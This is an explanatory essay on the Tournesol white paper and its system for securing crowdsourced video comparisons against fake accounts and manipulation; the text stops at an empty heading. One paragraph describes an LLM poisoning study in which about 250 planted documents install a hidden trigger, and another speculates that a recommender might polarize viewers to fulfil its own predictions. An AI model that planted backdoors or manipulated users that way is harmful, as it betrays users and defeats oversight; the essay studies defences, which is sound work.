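# The 2021 Tournesol white paper: a secure public database of human judgments for recommendation algorithms

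## The paper and its argument for a trustworthy database

Tournesol (French for "sunflower") is an open-source web platform where volunteers judge which of two YouTube videos deserves a wider audience. Software turns their comparisons into a score for each video, and the platform uses these scores to recommend videos. It also releases a public database of judgments so that researchers elsewhere can build or test other algorithms with them.

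Lê-Nguyên Hoang and fifteen co-authors set out the project in a 2021 white paper, *Tournesol: A quest for a large, secure and trustworthy database of reliable human judgments*. Hoang worked on the security of AI algorithms at EPFL, the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne. He also ran the YouTube channel Science4All, which had more than 200,000 subscribers according to his SICT Doctoral School profile. Two of the co-authors, El-Mahdi El-Mhamdi and Sébastien Rouault, had written doctoral theses at EPFL on machine learning that keeps working when some participants misbehave, and much of the paper's vocabulary comes from that field. Another, Mariame Tighanimine, had done research at the Conservatoire National des Arts et Métiers on how internet platforms weakened the French press and trade unions around the time of the Yellow Vest protests.

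Hoang told VentureBeat that the project grew out of five years of discussions with EPFL colleagues, and that he and a few friends spent a year building the platform in their spare time. In April 2021 they founded a nonprofit, the Tournesol Association, to support it. The white paper is dated late May of that year, and one of its figures shows the site's top recommendations on May 27. The preprint followed in July. A version was circulating by February 2021, and Hoang and his co-authors meant to keep updating it. Parts of the July text are now out of date. For example, the system that *Solidago* (2022) describes replaced the scoring algorithm in September 2023.

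### What a recommender learns from

A recommendation algorithm predicts what a user will do and uses the prediction to choose what to show them. YouTube does not publish its algorithm, but the general method is well known. The company logs what each person clicked, how long they watched and what they did next, and trains a statistical model on those logs. When the person comes back, the model estimates how each candidate video would do on some target, such as watch time, and the site shows the videos with the highest estimates. The company then logs the person's reaction and repeats the process. In this basic form, the logs don't record whether a video was accurate or whether the viewer was later glad to have watched it.

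According to YouTube's own figures, two billion people watched a billion hours of its videos a day, and recommendations accounted for 70% of that viewing. The LessWrong post *Tournesol, YouTube and AI Risk* quotes these figures but warns readers to treat them with caution.

### The case for securing the data first

The white paper begins with what it calls the "intermediate body crisis". Journalists, teachers and officials used to act as intermediaries, choosing which information to pass on to the public. Algorithms now make many of those choices, which is why the abstract describes them as "the de-facto regulators of our societies' information diet".

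It is harder to establish how much harm recommenders do than how much of what people see is chosen by them. VentureBeat recounts a single case from 2019, when Guillaume Chaslot, a former Google engineer, found YouTube's algorithm pushing a Russia Today video about the Mueller report ahead of hundreds of more popular ones, although it had only 50,000 views and made false claims. Vendrov and Nixon, whose 2019 essay *Aligning recommender systems as cause area* the white paper cites, blamed recommenders for addiction and political radicalization, but added a note in October 2021 conceding that the evidence for specific harms was "quite weak and speculative". Hoang also wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum that the impact of recommenders is very hard to quantify. The argument about data security still holds, because it depends only on the weaker premise that recommenders decide much of what people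 see, which is enough to make someone want to control them.

The next premise is that control over the data gives control over the algorithm. Data poisoning means corrupting a learning algorithm by feeding it fabricated or misleading data. An attack on a recommender can be simple. An organization runs thousands of accounts that watch a chosen video to the end, the model learns that people with certain habits enjoy it, and the site begins showing it to real people with those habits. Fake accounts are common, and the white paper cites a 2019 CNN report that Facebook had shut down 5.4 billion of them that year.

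Later work on language models suggests that a large dataset does not necessarily make a few false entries harmless. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues planted documents in the training text of models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. About 250 documents were enough to install a backdoor, a hidden trigger phrase that made the model produce gibberish. That number hardly changed with model size, even though the largest model was trained on over twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. The experiment shows that an attacker does not always need more false entries when the dataset is larger. It does not show that 250 false entries could manipulate YouTube's recommendations, which is a much subtler aim than making a model produce gibberish.

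A cleverer algorithm can filter out malicious reports only up to a point. Suppose three honest people score a video 6, 7 and 8, and two attackers each report 100. The average jumps to about 44, but the median, the middle value when the reports are sorted, is 8, which an honest person gave. If two more attackers report 100, four of the seven reports are 100, and so is the median. No other formula fixes this, because an algorithm that has only the reports to work with can't tell whether the three low scores or the four high ones are honest. The white paper states more generally that no algorithmic defence works once malicious sources form a majority.

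Hoang and his co-authors conclude from these premises that the first step towards safe large-scale algorithms is to collect a large, secure database of human judgments, before anyone designs a better recommender that uses it. They also thought companies were unlikely to build such a database unprompted. In *Google’s ethics is alarming*, a forum post of February 2021, Hoang complained that social and legal pressure for safety was far from sufficient.

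### Fake accounts, arbitrary behaviour and tactical answers

The danger to such a database comes in several forms, which call for different defences.

In a Sybil attack, one attacker runs many accounts to gain many votes. John Douceur named the attack in a 2002 paper on peer-to-peer networks. In the example above, the four attackers could be one person with four email addresses. Changing the formula doesn't prevent this, so the platform has to find out whether a different person is behind each account. Tournesol tries to do this through email checks and vouching, in which one user attests that another account belongs to a real person who uses no other account.

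Byzantine resilience applies after that check. A system has it if a minority of participants can behave arbitrarily and still do only limited damage to the result. The name comes from a puzzle about generals who must agree on a plan while some of them are traitors. Arbitrary behaviour includes malice, broken software and careless clicking, so the designer makes no assumption about motives. The median is resilient in this sense, unlike the average. The guarantee holds only for a minority, and an attacker who can create accounts freely can quickly turn a minority into a majority, so resilience depends on the defence against Sybil attacks.

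A real person with a single account may also misreport to get their way. In the earlier example with honest scores of 6, 7 and 8, if the third person reports 100 instead, the average rises from 7 to about 38, but the median stays at 7. For a single score, the median is strategyproof, meaning that participants serve their own aims best by answering truthfully. Licchavi, the learning framework behind the 2021 scoring algorithm, aims for a similar property with comparisons, where it is mathematically harder to achieve.

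### How far the claims hold

According to the abstract, "any algorithm trained on uncontrolled data must not be trusted". This is too strong if read literally. Spam filters learn from reports that anyone can file, and people sensibly rely on them because a mistake does little harm and the filter's owner can correct it. How far to trust an algorithm depends on how much an attacker could gain and how much damage an error would do. Both are large for a system that steers what two billion people watch, so the warning is reasonable in that case.

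The impossibility result is also narrower than it may seem, because it applies only to an algorithm that has nothing except the reports. An algorithm that also has a modest set of sources known to be honest can use them to judge the rest, even when the rest are mostly hostile. The result therefore shows that some of the data must be secure, but not that all of it must be. Hoang and his co-authors seem to accept this in practice. Their plans for later research include learning from video captions and channel descriptions, which uploaders write and can manipulate, and combining the database with large language models, which are trained on text scraped off the open web. Neither plan would make sense if their slogan were taken literally.

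"Controlled" means that Tournesol limits whose judgments count and how much weight each person has, not that anyone checks whether a judgment is correct. If most of its verified contributors sincerely admire a misleading video, the video will score well even if the security measures work as designed.

Security may be necessary, but it is not sufficient, and the white paper does not claim that it is. The paper says that young, technology-minded men are likely to be overrepresented among contributors, and that many judgments are likely to come from people who have not thought through the side effects of promoting a video to millions. An unrepresentative dataset can mislead an algorithm even if nobody has poisoned it. VentureBeat describes a study of a popular film-ratings dataset that held more ratings by men than by women, so an algorithm trained on it gave women less relevant suggestions.

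Securing the data would not fix everything wrong with recommenders. Hoang told VentureBeat that even when nobody is manipulating them, they favour "sensationalist, divisive, and angering content", because their owners want to hold people's attention. A perfectly secure log of clicks from verified humans would not change what those companies have chosen to maximize. Tournesol instead collects considered opinions about what other people should see. The case for collecting these opinions is separate from the argument about poisoning, and in some ways better, since it would hold even without attackers. YouTube could still ignore the result, and Hoang acknowledged that persuading large companies to use the scores was "a huge challenge".

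### Earlier collections of human judgments

Hoang and his co-authors say that no comparable dataset existed. That depends on what counts as comparable, because others had already gathered moral judgments online at far greater scale. The Moral Machine experiment (Edmond Awad and colleagues, *Nature*, 2018) asked visitors to a website whom a driverless car should spare in an unavoidable crash. It collected about 40 million decisions. The white paper cites it as an example of skewed participation. Its dilemmas were invented, and anyone could answer without proving who they were, which was reasonable for a study of attitudes but would be risky for a system that acts on the answers.

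WeBuildAI, which Min Kyung Lee and colleagues described in 2019, is closer to Tournesol in method. They worked with a food-rescue charity whose staff, donors, volunteers and recipient organizations compared pairs of possible deliveries. An algorithm learned a model of each participant's views and combined the models' votes to recommend where donations should go. Tournesol also uses comparisons, individual models and an aggregate that makes real recommendations. Lee and colleagues interviewed their participants, who felt the exercise had improved their ethical judgment and raised their trust in the system. Hoang and his co-authors want to repeat that inquiry with Tournesol's contributors. But the charity knew its participants, so it had little need to worry about impostors.

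Tournesol was new in combining open sign-up, an explicit defence against fake accounts, public data, and a subject on which powerful interests have reason to cheat. Others had already built an algorithm from people's ethical comparisons.

### The link to AI alignment

AI alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what people actually want. The white paper treats it mainly as a question about the objective function, the quantity that an algorithm tries to maximize. A recommender could in principle maximize Tournesol scores instead of watch time. Hoang and his co-authors also hope for "ethical language models", which would consistently write text that is beneficial to spread. They offer no method for either. They write that a trustworthy database "seems critical" but that it is unclear how best to use it, especially once the system has to suit individual users and withstand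 Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking what it stood for when someone optimizes it hard. They call this arguably the most challenging problem the project raises.

Hoang worried about more than bad videos. *Tournesol, YouTube and AI Risk*, which appeared by late February 2021 and discusses the earlier white paper, reports that he believed YouTube's algorithm had a high probability of becoming an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with broadly human-level abilities, within about ten years. The post's author was less convinced but thought the idea worth discussing. Google had the money and the researchers, every improvement in recommendations earned it more, and users uploaded 500 hours of video a minute for the algorithm to learn from. A system that maximizes viewing time might also learn to make its own predictions come true, for instance by polarizing viewers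 who then seek out polarizing videos.

Commenters pushed back on several of these steps. One pointed out that a model which learns from past records cannot alter those records, so training does little to favour self-fulfilling predictions. The author agreed that the danger applies more to reinforcement learning, where a system learns from the results of its own actions. Another commenter argued that a model a hundred times larger would have to bring in roughly thirty times the revenue to pay for itself, which better-targeted advertising seemed unlikely to achieve. This commenter became less sure while working through the calculation, because GPT-3 was about a hundred times the size of GPT-2 and much better. The same commenter also objected that YouTube was not trying to build an AGI, and that some company that was trying would get there first. Events since then have supported this objection,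 as the most capable general systems have developed from language models.

The disagreement was still open in September, when Hoang (2021) polled LessWrong readers in *Pathways* on whether a recommendation algorithm can become an AGI. Of the twelve people who answered, seven gave 15% or less and five, including Hoang, gave 95% or more. The lack of answers in between suggests that some were judging what is possible in principle and others what was likely to happen. A sceptic replied to *Pathways* that such an algorithm was unlikely to become an AGI, because predicting views from video titles and watch statistics does not reward planning in the physical world, and engineers who only want better recommendations will stop adding resources once the gains level off.

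The case for Tournesol need not depend on any of this. *Are we dropping the ball on Recommendation AIs*, a LessWrong post to which Hoang contributed, argues that recommenders raise other catastrophic risks merely by degrading the information people rely on. *Tournesol, YouTube and AI Risk* argues that the database would help alignment researchers even if YouTube's algorithm never became dangerous. They could use it as a benchmark for value learning, the attempt to infer what people value from data about them, or to study how alignment methods cope with data that contains real mistakes and attacks. The benchmark is the more ambitious use but the less certain one, because it works only if the comparisons express what contributors value on reflection, and the white paper doubts that all of them do. A flawed database would still be enough for studying mistakes and attacks.

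## What contributors are asked and what is stored

A contributor starts by choosing two videos they have watched. Tournesol's browser extension adds buttons below each YouTube video for comparing it immediately or saving it to a "rate-later" list. In the 2021 design, the two videos appeared side by side, and the contributor moved a slider. A position of 0 meant the left video was far better, 100 meant the right one was far better, and 50 meant the two deserved similar scores.

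A contributor who thinks more people should see a lecture on vaccines than a cooking video might put the lecture on the left, the cooking video on the right, and move the slider to 20. Tournesol stores who made the comparison, the two videos, the criterion, and the slider's position. The comparison enters the public database only if the contributor chose to rate both videos publicly. In 2021, contributors could also state their confidence on a scale from 0 to 3, where 0 had the same effect as skipping the question. Hoang and colleagues write that their algorithm used this number both to infer the contributor's own scores and to set how much those scores affected the global ones. Their published formula has no term for confidence, so it is unclear how this worked.

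The site also recorded how long contributors took to answer and how they moved the slider. Someone who dragged it to 90, went back to 40 and settled on 60 was probably less sure than someone who went directly to 60. The team hoped to use these records to work out which answers people had thought about.

Parts of this design changed later. In August 2023, Hoang, Beylerian and colleagues (2022) described the newer version in their paper on the scoring system, then titled *Tournesol* and later *Solidago*. In this version, contributors answered in whole numbers from −10 to 10, with negative numbers favouring the first video. The paper's description of a stored comparison does not include a confidence rating. If someone compared the same two videos twice, only the latest answer counted.

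### The ten criteria

New contributors see only one criterion, "should be largely recommended". Hoang and colleagues made it the default because it matters most to anyone building a recommender, and because they worried that ten questions at once would overwhelm newcomers. By 2023 the wording was "should be *more* largely recommended". Hoang, Beylerian and colleagues explain that contributors should put themselves in the algorithm's place and decide which video they would include more often in a recommendation box with limited space. A contributor who thinks both videos are excellent therefore still has to choose between them.

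The other nine criteria are optional, and contributors can skip any of them. The white paper defines them roughly as follows.

| Criterion | What a high score should mean |
| --- | --- |
| Reliable and not misleading | Nearly all viewers end up with a more accurate picture of the world, despite their biases |
| Important and actionable | The subject has major consequences, and viewers learn what they could do about it |
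| Engaging and thought-provoking | The video attracts a wider audience and makes them curious or ready to question their beliefs |
| Encourages better habits | Viewers feel motivated to improve themselves |
| Clear and pedagogical | Viewers can follow every step towards the conclusion |
| Layman-friendly | A very large audience can understand it |
| Diversity and inclusion | The video celebrates diversity and appeals to minority groups |
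| Resilience to backfiring risks | It is safe to show to all sorts of viewers, with little risk of misunderstanding |
| Entertaining and relaxing | Viewers enjoy it and unwind |

Users can choose how much each criterion counts in their recommendations. Hoang and colleagues also expected the nine optional answers together to give a more reliable verdict than the default question alone, but they did not know how to combine them. The site used a weighted sum for customized recommendations, which values every extra point of reliability equally, but they point out that the difference between a misleading video and a reasonably reliable one matters much more than the difference between a reasonably reliable video and an extremely reliable one. They planned to test different ways of combining the nine answers by checking the results against the default criterion.

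The Tournesol white paper warns researchers that most contributors will probably go by a criterion's name and not read its definition. This matters little for "entertaining and relaxing", which means about what anyone would guess. It matters more for "reliable and not misleading", which seems to ask whether a video's claims are true but is defined by what viewers end up believing. An accurate video that most people misunderstand would do well if judged by the criterion's name and badly if judged by its definition. Some names also combine two questions. A video about the death of the sun might be important without being actionable, but contributors have only one slider to rate both.

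### Comparisons instead of ratings

Hoang and colleagues considered the simpler approach of asking contributors to rate one video at a time on a Likert scale, a short row of options running from, for example, "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". They feared that contributors would overuse the extremes and interpret the same option differently, and they wanted finer distinctions than a few options allow.

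The Tournesol white paper gives the example of a mathematics video that only very rigorous people review. Suppose these reviewers rarely give more than three stars for reliability, while fans of a celebrity channel give five stars to almost everything. The mathematics video would then be rated less reliable than the channel's videos, even if no one had watched both. When a reviewer compares two videos instead, their strictness applies to both and largely cancels out.

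The slider brings back part of the problem, because people can still differ in how far they move it. The white paper shows the answers of two contributors who had rated similar videos. "aidjango" stayed close to the middle, while "le_science4all" gave much more extreme answers. The usernames suggest that even two co-authors of the paper used the slider differently. Scores inferred from their answers would differ even if the two agreed about every video, and the later scoring system is designed to correct for this.

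Comparisons also lose some information that a rating would provide. Someone who compares two terrible videos can report only which is less terrible. Hoang and colleagues stress that some videos should hardly be recommended at all, but the algorithm can learn this about a video only if people compare it, directly or through other videos, with ones they value.

Hoang, Beylerian and colleagues also concede that comparisons seem more demanding than ratings, which implies that fewer contributors will stay. They hope the extra effort will produce more thoughtful answers, and cite Agan and colleagues (2023) for the finding that thoughtful judgments are less likely to exclude people from other groups. This trade seems reasonable for a project that wants considered opinions, but it makes a large database, which the project also wants, harder to build. The project may be able to use both methods. *The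 Benefits of Diversity* (2026), which cites the white paper, is about combining comparisons with ratings.

### The data in 2021

Hoang and colleagues analysed the early database and found that a few contributors had supplied most of the ratings, while the majority had supplied very few, as is common on volunteer sites. Tournesol limits each person's weight, so the most active people could not outvote everyone else just by rating more, but the limit does not make up for the missing opinions of people who hardly took part.

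The white paper includes a graph with a dot for each video and a line between any two videos that someone had compared. It had a dense centre, but many videos had only weak links to the rest. A comparison measures only the difference between two videos, so an algorithm needs a chain of comparisons to place them all on one scale. If people have compared A with B and C with D, but neither A nor B with C or D, the comparisons don't show whether A is better than C. A single comparison between the pairs would put all four on one scale, but one careless answer there would shift C and D together relative to A and B. The graph combines all contributors' comparisons, but Tournesol infers scores for each person separately, and one person's own graph must be at least as sparse.

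The number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of videos, so more data does not automatically mean that a larger share of pairs has been compared. The 27,000 videos in the database by August 2023 could form about 364 million pairs, and contributors had compared at most about 0.04% of them. The choice of pairs therefore matters. Hoang and colleagues wanted the site to suggest comparisons that would link poorly connected videos or add information about neglected ones. They also wanted to spare contributors effort, which favours videos they have just watched, and these may not be the poorly connected or neglected ones.

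Most of the ten criteria were only weakly correlated, which is what the team wanted, since two criteria that always agree waste a contributor's time. The exceptions were "reliable and not misleading", "clear and pedagogical" and "resilience to backfiring risks", which overlapped with one another, and "important and actionable", which overlapped with "encourages better habits". The overlap in the first group is not surprising, because all three definitions concern whether viewers understand the video correctly. Another possible explanation is that people who like a video tend to rate it highly on every criterion, and the correlations alone can't show which explanation is right.

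The correlations were weaker among the top 10% of videos. Hoang and colleagues had expected this because of Berkson's paradox, a selection effect. A video that is weak on one criterion gets into the top group only if it is strong on others, so the criteria correlate less in that group than in the whole database. Users mostly see these top videos, so the criteria help more in choosing among recommendations than the overall correlations suggest.

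More than 50 videos were Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other video beat them on all ten criteria. The most reliable video and the most entertaining one both qualify, however badly they do on everything else. Hoang and colleagues reasonably take the number as a sign that customizable recommendations are useful, because users have many trade-offs to settle. But the number shows little about how good the videos were, because it is easy to be Pareto-optimal with ten criteria, and errors in the scores make it even easier.

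Many of the remaining videos would also have been Pareto-optimal if three or fewer others had been removed. Hoang and colleagues think this is because contributors mostly rated videos they considered worth recommending. If so, it would be hard to learn from the early database what algorithms should stop recommending, which the project also aimed to find out.

### Considered judgments and impulses

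To keep judgments independent, Tournesol does not let contributors see how others have voted while they compare two videos, VentureBeat reports. On sites that show votes, a single extra upvote can lead more and more people to upvote. However, in 2021 Tournesol's browser extension displayed a video's global score on its YouTube page, next to the likes and dislikes, so a contributor could easily have seen the score before judging the video.

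Hoang and colleagues distinguish preferences from "volitions", which are what people would prefer to prefer. *A Roadmap for Robust End-to-End Alignment* (2018) gives the example of someone who would choose a cat video over a mathematics video but would like to be someone who chooses the mathematics video. It connects volitions with what people would want if they knew more and thought more deeply. It also suggests the working assumption that the preferences people state when asked are closer to their volitions than the preferences an algorithm infers from their behaviour.

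Tournesol's method depends heavily on this assumption, which is plausible because someone who has just clicked on the cat video may well agree that the lecture deserves a larger audience. But contributors can recommend a lecture without having to watch it. Some answers may express what a contributor thinks other people ought to like, or what looks good in a public database, neither of which is quite a volition.

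The white paper proposes research on "volition learning", which would use response times and slider movements to estimate which answers were carefully considered. These clues are ambiguous, because a long pause could mean careful thought or an interruption, and a quick answer could come from someone who has thought about the subject for years. To calibrate such a method, researchers would need some answers that they know from other evidence to be carefully considered, such as those that contributors confirmed after hearing the arguments on both sides.

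### How large the database is

Hoang and colleagues wanted to create the largest ever dataset of reliable human judgments. In a VentureBeat interview around March 2022, Hoang said the lack of data was "by far" the main limitation. By August 2023, according to Hoang, Beylerian and colleagues, more than 7,000 contributors had made over 137,000 comparisons of over 27,000 videos. The September 2024 version of the *Solidago* paper reports over 190,000 comparisons and 35,000 videos.

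In August 2023 the database was growing by over 2,000 comparisons a week. The two totals imply growth of fewer than 1,000 a week over the following year, if both were up to date when the papers appeared. Tournesol was still seeking contributors, and appealed for "a very large panel of citizens" in the Chrome listing for its extension.

Tournesol's database is far smaller than the logs that recommenders learn from. *VK-LSVD* (2026), a public dataset of short-video viewing, has 40.8 billion interactions from 10 million users, more than 200,000 times the number of Tournesol's comparisons. Its 11.9 million dislikes alone outnumber those comparisons by about 60 to one. However, one of the simple recommenders tested on *VK-LSVD* counts more than ten seconds of watching as a positive signal, whereas a Tournesol contributor has to weigh one video against another. A comparison should therefore reveal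 far more about what people endorse than a ten-second view does, though probably not enough to make up for the difference in volume.

The more serious limitation is the small number of comparisons per video. Each comparison involves two videos, so the 2024 totals give an average of about 11 appearances per video, up from about 10 a year earlier. The number varies widely between videos, because the comparisons in 2021 were concentrated on a central group of heavily compared videos and there is no obvious reason why that would have changed. The database may be large enough to rank its most popular videos and to test scoring methods, but it probably contains only a few people's opinions of a typical video.

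## Who may vote, and what stays private

Tournesol's goal is for every active account to belong to a human who uses no other account. Evidence of this is called a proof of personhood. It is harder to obtain than evidence that someone is human, because a puzzle that keeps out software does not stop one person from opening two accounts. Hoang and colleagues admitted in 2021 that no reliable and scalable method existed for obtaining it.

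Cryptocurrencies prevent people from gaining influence by opening extra accounts, because they make influence expensive. Under proof of work, for example, influence depends on how much computing power a participant uses. Hoang, Beylerian and colleagues rejected such methods because they favour the rich, and because a very rich organization could still buy control.

In 2021 Tournesol verified accounts mainly through email addresses. Its managers kept a list of trusted domains by hand, and contributors could verify their accounts by confirming an address at one of them. The list included epfl.ch, who.int and rsf.org, which belong to EPFL, the World Health Organization and Reporters Without Borders. The managers trusted a domain if it seemed unlikely that anyone could create many fake accounts from it. A university, for example, gives addresses to its staff and students, and so in effect vouches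 for them. Gmail doesn't qualify because anyone can open several accounts there, and neither do personal domains, because the owner, or a hacker who takes over the domain, can create as many addresses as they like.

Hoang and colleagues called this solution "highly imperfect". It does not rule out fake accounts and, perhaps more importantly in their view, it excludes most potential contributors. Some people can also pass the check twice without cheating, for example a researcher with email addresses at both EPFL and the World Health Organization. The 2021 algorithm calculated individual scores for unverified contributors and used them for those people's own recommendations, but ignored them in the global scores that everyone else saw.

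### From vouching to trust scores

Hoang and colleagues hoped to admit more people by letting any account vouch for another. Each verified account would have a certain amount of vouching power, and an account that received enough of it would become certified. The white paper does not settle these amounts or the algorithm for processing vouches. A simple threshold is easy to abuse. If three vouches were enough and each person could give any number, three dishonest professors could certify a million fake accounts.

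Solidago uses an algorithm called LipschiTrust to give each account a trust score between 0 and 1 instead of a pass or a fail. LipschiTrust adapts EigenTrust, a 2003 method that works much like Google's PageRank. Hoang, Beylerian and colleagues explain the idea with a random walker who starts at a verified account, follows vouches from one account to the next, and occasionally starts over. The more often the walker visits an account, the more trust that account has. They modified EigenTrust because neither it nor its existing variants guaranteed a limit on how much a single account could affect the others.

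The calculation begins with the email check, which sets each account's starting trust. An address at a trusted domain gives a starting trust of 1 in the September 2024 version of the *Solidago* paper, or 0.8 in the August 2023 version, and any other address gives 0. Each contributor then passes on 80% of their trust without losing any of it. The algorithm divides this amount among the people they have vouched for and a "sink", an imaginary recipient that counts as five people. It adds what each account receives to that account's starting trust and caps the total at 1. It repeats these steps until the scores stop changing, which takes at most about 120 rounds for 7,000 accounts.

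A fully trusted contributor who vouches for one unverified person therefore passes on 0.8/6, or about 0.13. If the same contributor vouches for five people, each receives 0.8/10, or 0.08.

| People vouched for | Trust each receives | Trust each would receive without the sink |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.13 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.11 | 0.40 |
| 5 | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| 20 | 0.03 | 0.04 |

The sink limits how much trust people lose when someone who vouched for them also vouches for others. When a user vouches for a second friend, the first friend receives a seventh less trust, instead of the half they would lose without the sink. The drawback is that a single vouch adds little trust, so an unverified person needs eight fully trusted vouchers to reach full trust, even if none of them vouches for anyone else.

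The main theorem limits what one dishonest contributor can do by vouching. If a contributor's vouches were removed, the trust scores of all accounts would change by a total of at most four times that contributor's own trust. For example, a fully trusted but dishonest contributor can pass on at most 0.8 units of trust to a first group of fake accounts, which can pass on at most 0.64 to a second group, then 0.512 to a third, and so on. These amounts add up to 0.8/(1 − 0.8) = 4, so the contributor can control at most four units of trust through fake accounts, in addition to their own one.

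The sink makes this worst case hard to reach. If the cheat and all the fake accounts each vouch for five accounts, the fakes gain only about 0.67 in total. Getting close to four would take hundreds of fake accounts that all vouch for one another.

The theorem does not cover mistakes in the email check. Someone who broke into a trusted university's mail server could create a hundred accounts with full starting trust, and LipschiTrust would accept them all. The hand-kept list therefore remains critical to the whole system. Vouching for a friend also means asserting that the friend has no second account, which few people can really know.

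### Votes for people without trust

An account has some trust only if a chain of vouches links it to a verified account. A Gmail user who knows nobody on Tournesol has no trust, but Solidago still gives that user a small voting right on each video they rate.

The algorithm adds up the trust of everyone who rated the video, then gives the less trusted accounts some extra voting rights. Together, these extra rights can't exceed two votes plus a tenth of that sum. If ten fully trusted contributors and 100 accounts with no trust have all rated a video publicly, the limit is 2 + 1 = 3 votes, so each of the 100 gets 0.03 of a vote. With 1,000 such accounts, each would get 0.003 of a vote, and together they would still have three votes to the trusted contributors' ten.

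This works well for popular videos but less well for videos that few trusted people have rated, which are probably most of the videos on Tournesol. Hoang, Beylerian and colleagues calculate that two contributors with full voting rights can raise a video's score to 19.6 at most, just below the 20 it needs for Tournesol to recommend it. Untrusted accounts alone can't raise it further, however many there are, because together they get at most two votes. But one verified person who opened two Gmail accounts would have nearly three votes on a video that nobody else had rated, and by the same formula could raise its score to about 28. Under the 2023 settings, a single verified cheat could probably get an obscure video recommended, at least until honest contributors rated it lower.

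### Whose opinions count

These rules give the most weight to people with addresses at universities and similar institutions, and then to people they know. Hoang and colleagues expected young, technology-minded men to be overrepresented among the contributors, and the email check probably also skews the votes towards people with an academic education.

The white paper proposes giving stronger voting rights to members of under-represented communities. If women were 20% of contributors but half of the population, each woman's vote would have to count four times as much as each man's for both groups to have equal weight. Hoang, Beylerian and colleagues note that malicious contributors would then have an incentive to claim membership of groups with extra weight. In this example, a man could quadruple his influence by claiming to be a woman. Tournesol's vouches don't cover gender or ethnicity,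 and verifying those traits would mean collecting sensitive documents. Larger weights also make the result depend on a few individuals, who may not be typical of their group.

Hoang and colleagues also wanted experts to have more say on technical subjects such as vaccination and climate change, especially about reliability. They link this to Condorcet's jury problem of how a group should vote on a question with a correct answer. Nitzan and Paroush, whose 1982 paper they cite, showed that if voters make independent errors, each vote should have a weight of ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the probability that the voter is right. An expert who is right 90% of the time should count about five times as much as a layperson who is right 60% of the time. This reasoning suits "reliable and not misleading" much better than "entertaining and relaxing", because it is hard to say what an expert on the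 latter would be right about. Someone must also decide who the experts are. Hoang, Beylerian and colleagues suggest that people or institutions could vouch for a contributor's degrees, and that Tournesol could ask organizations such as Amnesty or the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change which videos their members recommend most.

Tournesol had adopted neither kind of weighting by September 2024, when Hoang, Beylerian and colleagues still listed both as future work. According to VentureBeat, the team was working in 2022 on a less drastic idea, which was to show separately how journalists and subject-matter experts had voted. Users could then decide how much to defer to those groups, and nobody would gain extra influence over the global score by posing as an expert.

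VentureBeat also raised broader objections to crowdsourcing. People who are passionate about a cause are more likely to sign up, while others never hear of the site or don't have a computer that can run Chrome. Voters may be swayed by emotion, by agreement with a video or by familiarity with its source, even if the video is inaccurate. Hoang acknowledged these problems but told VentureBeat that crowdsourcing was a sensible replacement for algorithms that put engagement ahead of almost everything else and that outsiders cannot audit.

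This is a good reason to try Tournesol, but its contributors may still be unrepresentative of YouTube's users. YouTube's logs at least cover nearly all of them. The account checks don't help much either. If most supporters of a cause had Gmail addresses and no vouches, the limit on untrusted accounts would reduce their influence, but it would also reduce the influence of a large group of ordinary newcomers.

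### Public and private ratings

A comparison is public only if the contributor rated both videos publicly, so one private rating can hide several comparisons. Suppose someone compares three videos with one another and marks only the second as private. Anyone can then download the comparison of the first with the third, but the two comparisons involving the second stay on Tournesol's server.

Private comparisons still count towards global scores. Hoang and colleagues encouraged people to make their judgments public, because public data helps researchers, but accepted that social and political pressure makes some judgments dangerous to publish. For example, an employee might want to recommend a video that criticizes their employer. The private setting hides the judgment from the employer but not from Tournesol, whose server stores and processes everything.

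Tournesol also asked contributors for their degrees, areas of expertise and demographic data, and gave them the same choice to keep the answers private. It wanted to use this information to measure how unrepresentative its contributors were and eventually to correct for it. In 2021 the algorithms did not yet use the private answers, so people who gave them were trusting Tournesol with sensitive data for later research.

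The public data carries a CC BY-SA licence. Anyone may copy and adapt it, even commercially, if they credit the source and release any adapted version under the same terms. Contributors who change their minds about publishing a judgment cannot recall copies that others have already downloaded. The white paper makes further requests that the licence does not enforce. It asks people to reuse the data responsibly and to avoid purposes such as targeted advertising, especially for products that are bad for contributors or for humanity. It also asks them to pay attention to strategyproofness, because if a large company used the comparisons in a way that rewarded exaggeration, contributors would have a reason to exaggerate on Tournesol, which would damage the database for everyone.

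Private votes protect contributors but also create a security problem. Outside researchers can search the public data for signs of cheating, such as dozens of accounts that give nearly identical answers, but only Tournesol can search the private data. Hoang, Beylerian and colleagues therefore call private comparisons a vulnerability, and Solidago halves a contributor's voting right on any video they rate privately. This limits what an attacker can do with private votes and gives everyone a reason to vote publicly. The same penalty applies to an honest person who fears retaliation, who has more to lose by voting publicly than the owner of a fake account. The halving looks like a rough compromise, and the paper gives no derivation of the figure.

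### What the scores can reveal

Tournesol's published scores can reveal something about comparisons that are left out of the public download. Because the code is open, an outsider can recalculate a video's score from the public data and compare it with the official one. Any difference is probably due to private ratings. An employer who knew that only one employee was likely to have rated a certain video could use the difference to learn something about that employee's rating.

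Differential privacy is the standard protection against this kind of inference. It requires enough randomness in the published results that removing any one person's data changes the probability of any outcome by at most a small factor, *e*^ε. A smaller ε means stronger privacy. In 2021, Hoang and colleagues considered their privacy protection very reasonable but wanted a deeper analysis. Hoang, Beylerian and colleagues state that Tournesol did not provide differential privacy as of August 2023, and the September 2024 version of their paper reports no change.

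*Robust Sparse Voting* (Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2024) describes how to add differential privacy to Mehestan, the voting algorithm from which Solidago takes its method of putting contributors' scores on a common scale. Mehestan limits how far one voter can move a score, so random noise of about the size of that limit divided by ε is enough to hide whether the person voted. Protection against manipulation therefore reduces the noise needed for privacy.

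The noise would still make scores much less accurate at Tournesol's size. With the 2023 settings and an ε of 1, it would typically move a score near zero by up to about 10 points on the displayed scale, which is half the score a video needs to be recommendable. The formula also seems to add too little noise to protect people who rate many videos. Allouah and colleagues state the guarantee for the whole list of scores, but they set the noise according to how far a voter can move a single score. Someone who rates fifty videos affects at least fifty scores, and an observer learns more by combining them than from any one alone. Covering that person would require either adding more noise or weakening the guarantee.

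### Decentralisation

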